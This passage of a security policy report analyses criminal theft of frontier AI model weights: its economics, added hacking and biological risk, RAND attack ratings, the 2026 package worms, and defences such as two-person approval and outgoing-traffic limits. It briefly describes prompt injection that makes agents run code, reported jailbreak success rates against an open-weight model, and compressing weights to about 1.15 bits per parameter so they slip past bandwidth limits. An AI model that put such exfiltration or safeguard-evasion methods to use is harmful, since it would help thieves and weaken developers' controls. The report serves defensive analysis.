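| OC2, professional opportunists | $10,000 | 17 days | 5 days |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates | $1 million | 4.8 years | 1.4 years |

RAND meant these budgets to cover the theft itself, so they are only a guide to how much money such groups have. Even so, the result hardly depends on the rental price. A syndicate could easily afford to run the model for a year, and a professional working alone could afford a week or two, long enough for one planned attack. Some thieves would pay nothing because they could run the model on stolen cloud accounts, much as the intruders who reached Fireworks AI's research machines in October 2026 ran their own work on them.

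A server that a criminal can afford may still be poor value. UK AISI gave models 100 million tokens each to attack a simulated company network. At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Renting the server for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour costs $17,280, which would buy about 375 of the GLM-5.2 runs. A criminal who wants fewer than that would save money by paying somebody else to run an open-weight model. Renting the server makes sense for a group that can keep it busy, can rent out time on it, or needs an ability it cannot buy.

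A stolen model would also cost about as much to run as a free one. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to Digital Applied (2026), and at one byte each they would fit on the same server. But a stolen model could be harder to set up. Developers and users of popular open-weight models have written free software for running them. A stolen closed model with an unusual architecture would come with none unless the thief also took the developer's own software, which the seller of Mistral's code claimed to have. Engineers who run models professionally could probably write a replacement, but a gang that makes its money from malicious emails would have to hire them, and anyone it hired could talk to the police.

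The criminals most likely to use a stolen model themselves are cybercrime syndicates with technical staff and professional hackers who already run large models. Most other thieves would sell the weights or threaten to publish them. Publication matters most for society because it gives the model to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

### How much would a theft add to society's risk?

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. He warned that a hostile non-state actor who stole an advanced model's weights could put all of humanity in danger, and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in a moment. He asked the companies for details of their defences and for data on every known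 attempt by China or other hostile actors to reach their weights illegally (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

The companies did not immediately comment, and Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. Khanna's letters that week to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI instead dealt with their plans for superintelligent systems and ways to shut them down, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*.

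Members of Congress had raised theft before, but mainly as espionage. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) describes identical letters that senators sent to nine companies in April, asking how they vet staff and how many Chinese nationals with access to model weights they employ. Khanna's warning about non-state actors is more relevant to theft by criminals, but it is harder to assess because it depends on what criminals could do without stealing anything.

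Criminals can already do a good deal without stealing a model. Stolen accounts give them cheap access to the strongest public models, though with the safeguards still in place. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at the security company GuidePoint said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. If free models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, stealing a closed model adds little to what criminals can do.

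UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A newer estimate by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI puts the gap in general ability at four months, so closed models seem to have a larger lead in hacking than in most other areas.

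A model that is only a few months behind the best can still be much less capable. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached 28.5. In July 2026, a thief who stole one of those American models would have had abilities that no downloadable model offered.

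In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, calling it the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do the same. It produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

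Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own safeguards, so its comparison needs independent support, and two sources provide some. American government evaluators also rate GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

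For hacking, the harm to society from a stolen model is roughly the head start that defenders lose. If criminals had stolen Mythos Preview in April, they would have gained about five months. That time could still have mattered, because defenders were using it to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic's selected users found more than 10,000. Attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time.

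Closed models have since improved. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test. The tests differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that stealing Astra would give criminals new capabilities. They may not need it for simpler work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a test by A Security, an Israeli company, in which models searched purpose-built web applications for planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, at 81 cents per confirmed flaw. These applications are easier targets than a browser, but many criminals make their living from flaws of about that difficulty.

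Khanna's argument is stronger in biology. UK AISI warns that its hacking results do not show anything about other abilities, so the gap of four to seven months cannot be assumed to hold for biology. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4, including tighter protection of its weights, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies called these decisions precautions. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which stolen weights do not provide.

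The argument that free models will soon catch up is less reassuring in biology. A company can recover from a ransomware attack and repair the flaw that let the attackers in, but an outbreak started during a four-month gap would not end when free models caught up. Stolen accounts are also a poor substitute for stolen weights in biology, because someone using an account still has to get past the classifiers.

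Khanna's warning also applies to thefts by criminals who want money, though they have little reason to start an outbreak themselves. Very few terrorists could break into a leading developer, but if an extortionist publishes the stolen weights, anyone can get them, including people who want to cause mass deaths.

On present evidence, a stolen frontier model would make criminal hackers more dangerous only for several months. The added biological risk from any one theft is probably small, but nobody has measured it, and the harm could be far greater. Both estimates assume that other developers will keep publishing strong models soon after the closed ones appear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. If such delays grew longer or governments restricted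 open publication, criminals would have less to download and a theft would add more risk.

### What stolen know-how is worth

The value of a stolen algorithmic insight depends on who ends up with it, since it is of little use without chips, data and engineers. Suppose a training method cuts the computing needed for a model by a third. It would save $100 million for a company about to spend $300 million on a training run, and more if it also works for later models. A gang that doesn't train models would gain only what such a company will pay for the method.

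Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful. Anyone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A stolen insight gives an advantage until other researchers find it independently or something better replaces it, which can take weeks or years.

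Criminals could make some use of stolen techniques that improve a finished model. The same researchers warn that these are often cheap and simple enough for a small team, or even one person, to apply to a model that anyone can download. A gang could not use a new method for training a model with trillions of parameters, but with a few rented chips it could use a stolen technique to make GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws in software.

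## Closing the ordinary ways in

Criminals who want an AI developer's secrets usually start with the same routes they would use to break into any other company, such as a stolen password, an outdated server or a careless supplier. They rarely need a method designed for AI, so much of the protection is ordinary corporate security, which works best where the developer applies it to every machine.

### Which attacks criminals can carry out

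RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from deceiving an employee to a military takeover. The experts rated the chance that a single attacker of a given class succeeds, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table lists every method rated at least 3, or roughly even odds, for lone professionals (OC2) or for crime syndicates and insiders (OC3).

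| Category | Methods in it | Rated 3 or more for OC2 | Rated 3 or more for OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws that already have a fix (4) | Flaws that already have a fix (4); flaws unknown to the vendor (4); reported flaws without a full fix (3) |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Social engineering (4); exposed credentials (3); expanding access already gained (3) | Social engineering (5); expanding access (5); exposed credentials (4); guessing passwords (3) |
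| Undermining the access control system | 4 | None | None |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | None | Wrong settings (3); less secure copies (3) |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompts that make a system run code (3) | Flaws in machine-learning software (4); tampering with its supply chain (4); prompts that make a system run code (4) |
| Reaching isolated networks or signals | 3 | None | None |
| Physical access | 7 | None | Planted portable devices (4); access to sensitive systems (3); access to devices elsewhere (3) |
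| Supply chain | 3 | None | Services and equipment (4); outside code (4) |
| Human intelligence | 5 | None | Bribes (4); extortion (4) |

Lone professionals (OC2) have five such methods, and syndicates or insiders (OC3) have nineteen. The experts gave OC3 the lowest rating for nine other methods, including armed break-ins and getting an agent hired by the developer. The rating for bribery rises from 1 for OC2 to 4 for OC3, partly because each rating describes the most capable attacker in a class, and OC3 includes people who already work for the developer.

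The ratings are for an average technology company with SL1 security, so a careful developer should do better. An attack also counts as successful if it brings the attacker a step closer to the weights. Suppose a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the midpoint of the range for a rating of 4. All three would succeed about 34 per cent of the time. If the developer cuts one step to 10 per cent, the chance of a theft falls to about 5 per cent, unless the attackers find another way to take that step.

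Some ratings are probably too low now. RAND gave lone professionals only a 2 for tampering with the outside code that a developer uses. In May 2026 TeamPCP published the source code of the software it had used for such tampering, and other attackers soon modified and reused it, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* (2026), a monthly review by the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. AI may have made the other ratings too low as well. In a newer RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with human hackers. They caution that realistic tests would need defenders who can notice an attack and respond, so their results don't translate directly into new ratings.

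### Stolen logins and deceived staff

Social engineering means tricking a person into giving access, often with an email or text message that leads to a fake login page. Many companies ask for a six-digit code as well as a password, but an employee who believes the page is real will type in the code too. The attackers then enter it on the real page before it expires.

Security keys and passkeys prevent criminals from using fake login pages to break into accounts. The employee's device holds a secret that never leaves it and uses the secret to sign a new challenge at each login. The signature covers the address of the website the browser is visiting, so a signature made on a fake page does not work on the real one. In August 2022 criminals directed employees of Twilio and Cloudflare, two American internet companies, to very similar fake login pages. They used the passwords they collected at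 Twilio to reach customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because the company required security keys.

Staff need a spare security key and a way to recover from losing both. Recovery becomes the weak point, because an attacker can phone the help desk and pretend to be a locked-out employee. The help desk has to confirm the caller's identity through a manager or in person, so a researcher who loses a key while travelling may lose a day's work.

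Secure login also does not protect against malicious software that an employee installs. In May 2026 criminals made fake installation pages for Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Code programming tools and pushed the pages up the search results. CERT-EU reports that developers who ran the commands on those pages installed software that stole their passwords. A company can offer its own catalogue of checked tools and block the rest, though programmers dislike waiting for approval and some will look for a way around the block.

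Criminals also collect credentials that staff have left in source code, chat messages or configuration files. Automatic scanners find many of these, but making credentials expire is safer. A program can request a temporary credential from a central service each time it needs one, so a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. Engineers have to rewrite old scripts to work this way, and if the central service fails, much of the company's work stops.

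An intruder who gets in through one employee's account will try to gain colleagues' access rights too. RAND's experts gave this step a score of 5 for OC3, so developers should expect it. The best protection is to give each account only the access its owner currently needs, and to remove that access when a project ends. Staff then have to request permissions more often, and managers who tire of the requests may approve them without reading them.

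RAND's list also includes leaving a malicious device where an employee will plug it in. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Blocking unapproved devices prevents most of these attacks, though it is somewhat inconvenient for engineers who test hardware.

### Outdated, exposed and forgotten systems

A software update that fixes a flaw also shows attackers where the flaw was. RAND's experts gave OC2 and OC3 the same rating of 4 for attacking systems whose owners haven't installed an available fix, so a syndicate's extra money and people seem to add little. The attacker behind the ENCFORGE ransomware got in through an unpatched flaw.

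Developers need to install security fixes quickly, and AI models are shortening the time they have. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks from published Firefox fixes. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, according to CERT-EU's summary. Installing a fix often means restarting a server, which interrupts any training run on it, so security teams have to agree with researchers when to pause the run and save the model. A team under pressure to finish a run will be tempted to postpone the fix.

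Attackers sometimes learn how to exploit a flaw before a fix exists. In May 2026 a researcher disclosed a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, along with code that demonstrated it. The flaw, called Dirty Frag, let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, and most major versions of Linux had no fix at the time. A developer can only limit such attacks by keeping people off the machine. The same month, the security company Palo Alto Networks announced a flaw that let attackers control its firewalls without logging in. Customers could reduce the risk by limiting the vulnerable login page to trusted networks or switching it off.

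Wrong settings can also let attackers in, such as when an engineer leaves a storage folder open to the public or starts a test database without a password. Companies can use software to compare every system's settings with an approved template, and can scan their own internet addresses as an outsider would. Most staff never notice these checks, but engineers can no longer set up servers by hand.

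Extra copies of the weights are harder to keep track of than a single guarded file. Training software regularly saves the unfinished model so that engineers can resume after a failure. Researchers make smaller versions for testing, and partners may also receive copies. An employee of one early customer leaked Mistral's "miqu" model from such a copy. A training run that saved a copy every day for three months would leave about 90, and those from the last few weeks might be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND rated attacks on less secure copies 3 for OC3 but 5 for state operations, which suggests that most companies have such copies and that finding them takes patience.

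An inventory records an owner, a location and a deletion date for every copy of a model's weights. Weights files are large, so a search of the company's storage can find unregistered copies fairly easily, though a heavily quantised copy or one split into pieces is easier to miss. The drawback is that researchers sometimes need a version the system has already deleted and have to train it again.

### Model files that run code

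A company that guards its own weights can still let in an attacker through open-weight models, which its engineers download to compare with their own or build on. Many older model files use pickle, a format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and these can call almost any function on the computer. Just loading the file can therefore run an attacker's program with all the permissions of the person who loaded it. In 2024, researchers at Wiz got into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious file of this kind.

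Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. Each file lists the name, type, dimensions and position of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. These files also load faster, so engineers lose almost nothing by switching. They can convert older models once, on a machine that holds no secrets and has no connection to the company's network.

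A safer format does not remove every danger. Some models with unusual architectures come with their own Python code, which is not stored in the safetensors file, so an engineer has to trust it separately. The loading software can also have flaws. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, had long offered a restricted mode meant to load pickle files safely. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that in older versions a specially made file could still run code in that mode. Companies should therefore load unfamiliar models on isolated machines whatever the format, though this slows down researchers who want to try a new release on the day it appears.

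RAND's experts rated prompts that make a system run code 3 for OC2, and considered them easier for criminals to use than flaws in machine-learning software. The threat concerns AI agents, models that can use tools and run commands. An attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the agent may carry them out. In May 2026 researchers reported an add-on for OpenClaw, an AI agent, that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps. An agent that works in an isolated environment without valuable credentials can do much less damage. Making an employee approve each command is another safeguard, but it uses up much of the time that agents save.

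### How the package worms of 2026 spread

Programmers build most software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package often brings in dozens of others that it depends on. Its code runs with the permissions of whoever installs or uses it, and programmers' machines often hold many keys for cloud accounts, code repositories and the package collections. Attackers poison a package by adding code that sends them these keys. If a stolen key lets them publish other packages, they can poison those too and collect keys from everyone who installs them. A program that spreads this way by itself is called a worm.

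The LiteLLM break-in, which led to the breach at Mercor, started on 19 March 2026, when TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy, a tool companies use to scan their own software for flaws. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of a related tool to its own code, so any company whose systems fetched the tool by one of those labels got the attackers' version. One such company was Berri AI, LiteLLM's maintainer, which traced its compromise to Trivy, according to VPN Central's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. The malicious code looked for server logins, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and files in which programmers store passwords.

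On 24 March TeamPCP used a stolen publishing key to release two poisoned versions of LiteLLM within 13 minutes. Researchers at FutureSearch noticed 69 minutes after the first release, according to the timeline in Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. A mistake in the malicious code had made it start so many copies of itself that it crashed their machine, and without that mistake the theft could have gone on for longer. Three days later, poisoned versions of another package, Telnyx, appeared. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces them to the same campaign.

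On 11 May TeamPCP started another worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, which reached more than 160 packages on npm and PyPI. Sharma writes in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 official TanStack packages through the project's own release system. They had tampered with stored files that the system reused between jobs, and had stolen the temporary credentials it used for publishing. Checking that the packages came from TanStack would presumably not have exposed the attack, because TanStack's own system had released them.

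The worm also got into Mistral AI's official Python package. OSV's *Malicious code in mistralai (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that the poisoned version stole credentials and tried to spread to every package it could reach and to stay on the machine. CERT-EU adds that it could destroy systems in Israel or Iran and left Russian-language ones alone. A Mistral customer could therefore have lost its keys just by installing Mistral's official software.

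### What the affected companies had to replace

OpenAI replaced its certificates twice in the spring of 2026. A software company signs its apps with a certificate so that computers can confirm who made them, and a thief with a copy could pass off a malicious program as ChatGPT. On 31 March, an automated OpenAI system with access to the certificate downloaded a poisoned version of Axios, a JavaScript package, while preparing Mac apps for signing. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the thieves had probably not obtained the certificate, but it replaced it anyway, rebuilt its Mac apps and gave users about a month to update.

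The TanStack worm led to the second replacement in May. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the two affected employees had access to code repositories containing signing certificates for the company's phone and computer apps, and OpenAI replaced all the certificates. It also replaced every credential in the affected repositories, ended the employees' login sessions and temporarily restricted the release of new code. Limiting each employee's access kept the intruders out of most of the company's code, but the certificates should probably not have been in a code repository.

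The same worm hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and was not an AI developer, on the same day. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) gives an unusually full account. The company immediately replaced the stolen credentials but missed one. Three days later, a thief used that credential to copy all its code repositories, and then demanded money. The copying had started about 43 hours before the security team learned of the demand. The company refused to pay.

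The clean-up occupied much of the engineering department. Staff checked 1,200 repositories for tampering, reviewed 280 connected applications, and carried out 2,300 reviews of changes to a single critical repository. The company froze less urgent changes to its software for more than a week, and allowed each repository back into use only after moving it to temporary credentials with narrow permissions. A similar freeze would set back an AI developer that was racing to release a model.

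### Making poisoned packages less likely and less useful

OpenAI blamed the Axios incident on two settings in its system. One identified a tool by a label that could be moved to a different version, and the other allowed the system to install a package that was only hours old.

Programmers can avoid the risk of movable labels by pinning the exact version of a package. They specify a long code calculated from the package's contents, and if anyone alters the contents, the code no longer matches and the installation stops. The Trivy attack would have failed against companies that had pinned the tool this way before 19 March. But someone has to keep the pins up to date, and a developer may use thousands of packages. Automatic tools can suggest the updates, but a person who approves hundreds of them a week is unlikely to read each one.

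A minimum age setting makes the installer ignore any version published within, say, the last three days. This works because somebody usually finds a poisoned package quickly, and the 69 minutes for LiteLLM would have been well within the limit. It doesn't help against malicious code that stays hidden for weeks. The delay also applies to urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve an exception the same day. Otherwise the company leaves known flaws open, which RAND's experts thought even lone criminals could exploit.

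Developers can also separate the machines that download and test outside code from those that hold certificates and publishing keys. A poisoned package on a test machine then has no certificates or keys to steal. This adds a step to each release and more ways for it to go wrong, so programmers need a good reason to accept it. The separation can break down when two jobs share stored files, as happened at TanStack.

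Temporary credentials limit the damage when other measures fail. In the LiteLLM case, up to five days passed between the poisoning of Trivy and the use of the stolen publishing key. A credential that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by then. Temporary credentials are weaker against malicious code running inside the release system, which can use them before they expire, as TanStack's attackers did. Requiring a second person to approve each release would stop a worm from publishing on its own but would delay urgent fixes.

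### Limiting what suppliers can see

Several of the losses in 2026 came through suppliers, including those at Mercor and Fireworks AI. Yet RAND rated attacks through vendors with access to information only 2 for OC3. That rating makes sense for weights, since few suppliers hold them, but it is not much help in judging the risk to the customer records, training instructions and keys that suppliers do hold.

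Companies can start by sending their vendors less data. Mixpanel could presumably have counted visits to OpenAI's developer site using random numbers in place of customers' names and email addresses. A developer that buys training data can divide its instructions among several vendors, so that a thief who breaks into one learns only part of the method. But the developer's staff then have to write and check several sets of instructions, and the vendors' experts may do worse work when they can't see the purpose of a task. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this kind of protection for know-how an addition to securing model weights, not a substitute.

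Each supplier should also have its own key, with permission to do only one job. The key that Cursor had given Fireworks evidently gave more access than Fireworks needed. When a supplier announces a breach, its customers should cancel that supplier's keys the same day, without waiting to learn what was taken.

Developers find it hard to limit some suppliers' access. In May GitHub confirmed that intruders had accessed about 3,800 of its internal repositories after one employee installed a malicious extension for a code editor. GitHub found no evidence that customers' data outside those repositories was affected, but many AI developers store code on GitHub. They could host their code themselves, though a small company might well do this less securely than GitHub.

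### Signs that a control has stopped working

Security measures tend to lapse where nobody checks them. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing a minimum package age across the company, but the setting had not yet reached the two devices that the TanStack worm infected about six weeks later. The share of machines that have a setting is therefore a better measure than whether the company has adopted it. A security team can check for the following signs.

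| Control | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Security keys or passkeys | Accounts that can still log in with a password and a code; a rise in help-desk resets |
| Temporary credentials | A key that still works after its supposed expiry date |
| Limited permissions | Accounts with access that their owners haven't used for months |
| Prompt security fixes | Internet-facing systems that have missed the deadline; exceptions that nobody has closed |
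| Inventory of copies | A search of storage that finds weights nobody registered |
| Safe model files | Pickle files on machines that can reach internal systems |
| Pinned and delayed packages | Machines without the setting; frequent use of the exception |
| Isolated build systems | A job that can both download outside code and read a certificate or publishing key |
| Limits on suppliers | A supplier's account that can open data unrelated to its contract |

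Companies can also plant false credentials among the real ones. No employee or program has a reason to use them, so any attempt to log in with one almost certainly means a thief has collected it. They cost very little and could have warned Grafana Labs before the ransom demand did, if the thief had tried a false credential before the real one.

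## Keeping the weights inside the data centre

Some intruders will get past ordinary security, so a developer has to plan for one who has already taken over an engineer's account or a server on the internal network. To steal a model, the intruder still has to find a copy of the weights, get access to read it, and move a very large file out before anyone notices. RAND's SL3 benchmark lists the minimum measures for stopping crime syndicates and insiders, and these mostly make it harder to find and read the file. Hardware limits on how fast data can leave appear only at SL4, although Anthropic has introduced an early form of traffic limit as part of its protection against criminals.

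### Few copies, on machines that do nothing else

By SL2, a developer already encrypts the stored weights, holds the keys in a separate system and tracks copies across its network. SL3 adds central storage with restricted access, on dedicated machines that hold only the weights and the data needed to protect them. Staff should not read email or install code editors on these machines, which removes many of the openings that criminals normally use. The security researcher Mark Dowd, quoted by RAND, said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He meant that any code an attacker can reach will eventually turn out to have a flaw, so the developer should expose less of it.

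A developer can't keep just one copy of a model's weights. Developers use the weights for training, research, internal work and the public service, and some customers run the model on their own premises. A popular model may run on thousands of servers. Each server has to decrypt the weights before calculating with them, unless it has special hardware that keeps them encrypted in use. Encrypting the stored file therefore protects the weights if someone steals a disk or backup, but does little against an intruder who controls a running server.

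Central storage fails when people work around it, usually because it is slow. A researcher who waits every morning for a terabyte of weights to load will be tempted to leave a copy on a faster disk. The storage log can reveal such copies. Every complete read of the weights should match a recorded server start or training job, and if one doesn't, somebody has probably made a copy.

### Using a model without reading the file

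An engineer testing a model needs only its answers or scores, and a researcher adapting one can save the new version straight to central storage. At SL3, staff therefore reach the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. Under the benchmark, this software should offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside code as possible. A testing service, for example, could accept the name of a model and a list of questions, and return the answers. If the service has no command that returns the weights, an intruder with an engineer's account can misuse the model but can't easily take it.

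Researchers who study a model's internal workings are harder to accommodate, because they need to see the numbers inside it. The software could return the calculations for one layer at a time and limit how much each person receives per day. It protects very little if researchers can run their own programs alongside the weights, because those programs can read the whole file. Debugging tools create the same problem, and an error report that saves a crashed server's memory may contain part of the model.

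Such gaps show up in the amount of data each person receives. A test normally returns a few megabytes, so someone whose account has received many gigabytes has either found a flaw in the software or been given too much access. A growing list of exceptions is another warning sign, since it usually means the software doesn't support the work people have to do.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's researchers expect the conflict to ease with software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it. That seems right for most staff, but the engineers who maintain the storage and the software can usually still get to the weights.

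### Approval by a second person

SL3 also calls for more than one person to authorise sensitive work on the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company does this under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale whose security measures are meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, from stealing weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request, and the permission expires automatically after a limited time. An intruder who has taken over one account, or a gang that has bribed one employee, would still need to deceive, bribe or control a second person, or hope that person approves the request carelessly.

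Carelessness is the more likely failure, as with any frequent access request. It would appear in the log as approvals given within seconds, or as the same two people always approving each other. A security team can test for it by occasionally sending a request that should be refused. An intruder on the engineer's laptop could also wait for a genuine approval and use the open session, so the time limit should be short. Most companies keep an emergency account that skips approval, and any use of it should raise an alarm immediately.

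Some intruders would try to change the software that enforces the rule, so Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to the relevant code and a cryptographic signature on each change. It also blocks unapproved programs from running on staff devices. In 2025 it said it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses to our controls".

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard protects against fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. It covers employees who have no access to the systems that process weights, but excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not promise to stop anyone who can submit a request under the two-person rule, although the rule still hinders them. SL3 makes no such exception. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it said it would keep improving its defences against these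 insiders.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

An intruder who can read the weights still has to send them out of the data centre. The servers that hold a model normally send out answers as text, which takes up far less space than the weights. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves these servers and block any unusual flow. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025, but expected to lower them until it would be very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even for an intruder who had broken through most other defences. Setting the limits also required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

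The time a theft takes follows from simple division:

transfer time in seconds = size of the file in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A one-terabyte file has 8 trillion bits. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, sending it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the file holds one trillion parameters at one byte each, a thief who compresses them to 1.15 bits per parameter can send them at the same speed in about 13 days.

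The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 240,000 bits. The last column of the table shows how many such users each limit would allow if they spread their use evenly over the day.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | One terabyte | Same model at 1.15 bits per parameter | Text users served per day |
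|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 360,000 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 32 hours | 3.6 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3 hours | 36 million |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2 hours | 19 minutes | 360 million |

People don't spread their use evenly, so a real limit would have to be higher than the table suggests. Images, speech and video also need far more bandwidth than text. The same researchers estimate that one megabit per second would serve about 7,000 users who each receive one image a day, 360 who also listen to half an hour of speech, or nine who also watch half an hour of video. They suggest producing images and speech on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model send only text. Those machines also hold models, but usually less valuable ones.

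A text service with 100 million daily users needs about 280 megabits per second on average. An intruder who could use all of that could copy a terabyte in eight hours. If the developer divided the service into 100 separate groups of servers with 2.8 megabits per second each, an intruder inside one group would need 33 days. This only helps if the intruder can't get into the other groups, since someone in all 100 could take a different piece of the weights from each. For the same reason, a limit on each server protects less than a limit on the whole group.

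The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to customers, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful. Each view may be right for some services. A small text service could operate under a limit that makes theft take weeks, but a large video-generation service could not.

Delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in the meantime. Grafana Labs learned of its theft about 43 hours after the copying began. In that time, a thief copying at one megabit per second would have moved 19 gigabytes, or 13 per cent of the compressed model in the table, and one copying at ten megabits per second would have moved the whole model. A theft may not be worth finishing if it takes longer than about four months, the time open-weight models need to catch up.

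Traffic limits tend to fail through exceptions. The developer raises the limit for a busy launch and forgets to lower it, or users complain about slow answers until somebody switches it off. Developers also sometimes need to move weights out of a data centre. Copying a model to a new site under the limit would take 93 days, so there has to be a faster route, and an intruder will look for it. That route should need a second person's approval and stay closed when not in use. Intruders can also switch off a limit that runs on a server they control, so it should run on separate network equipment. To check that the limit works, the security team can compare the amount of data that left the building with the total size of the answers in the log, and investigate any large difference.

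### How far a thief could compress the weights

The 1.15 bits in the table come from experiments by Brown and colleagues. Developers who compress a model need the compressed version to run fast, which limits how much they can throw away. A thief can compress the model further, even if that badly damages it, and repair it after the theft, when there is no longer any hurry.

The researchers divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, so they had to store only its position in the list. They repeated this on the remaining errors. They then rebuilt a full-sized model and trained it on public text to recover what it had lost.

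They tested this fully on two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects and on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. AQLM is a leading method for compressing models that must still run fast.

| Model and original score | Bits kept per parameter | Score after compression and repair | Score with AQLM |
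|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

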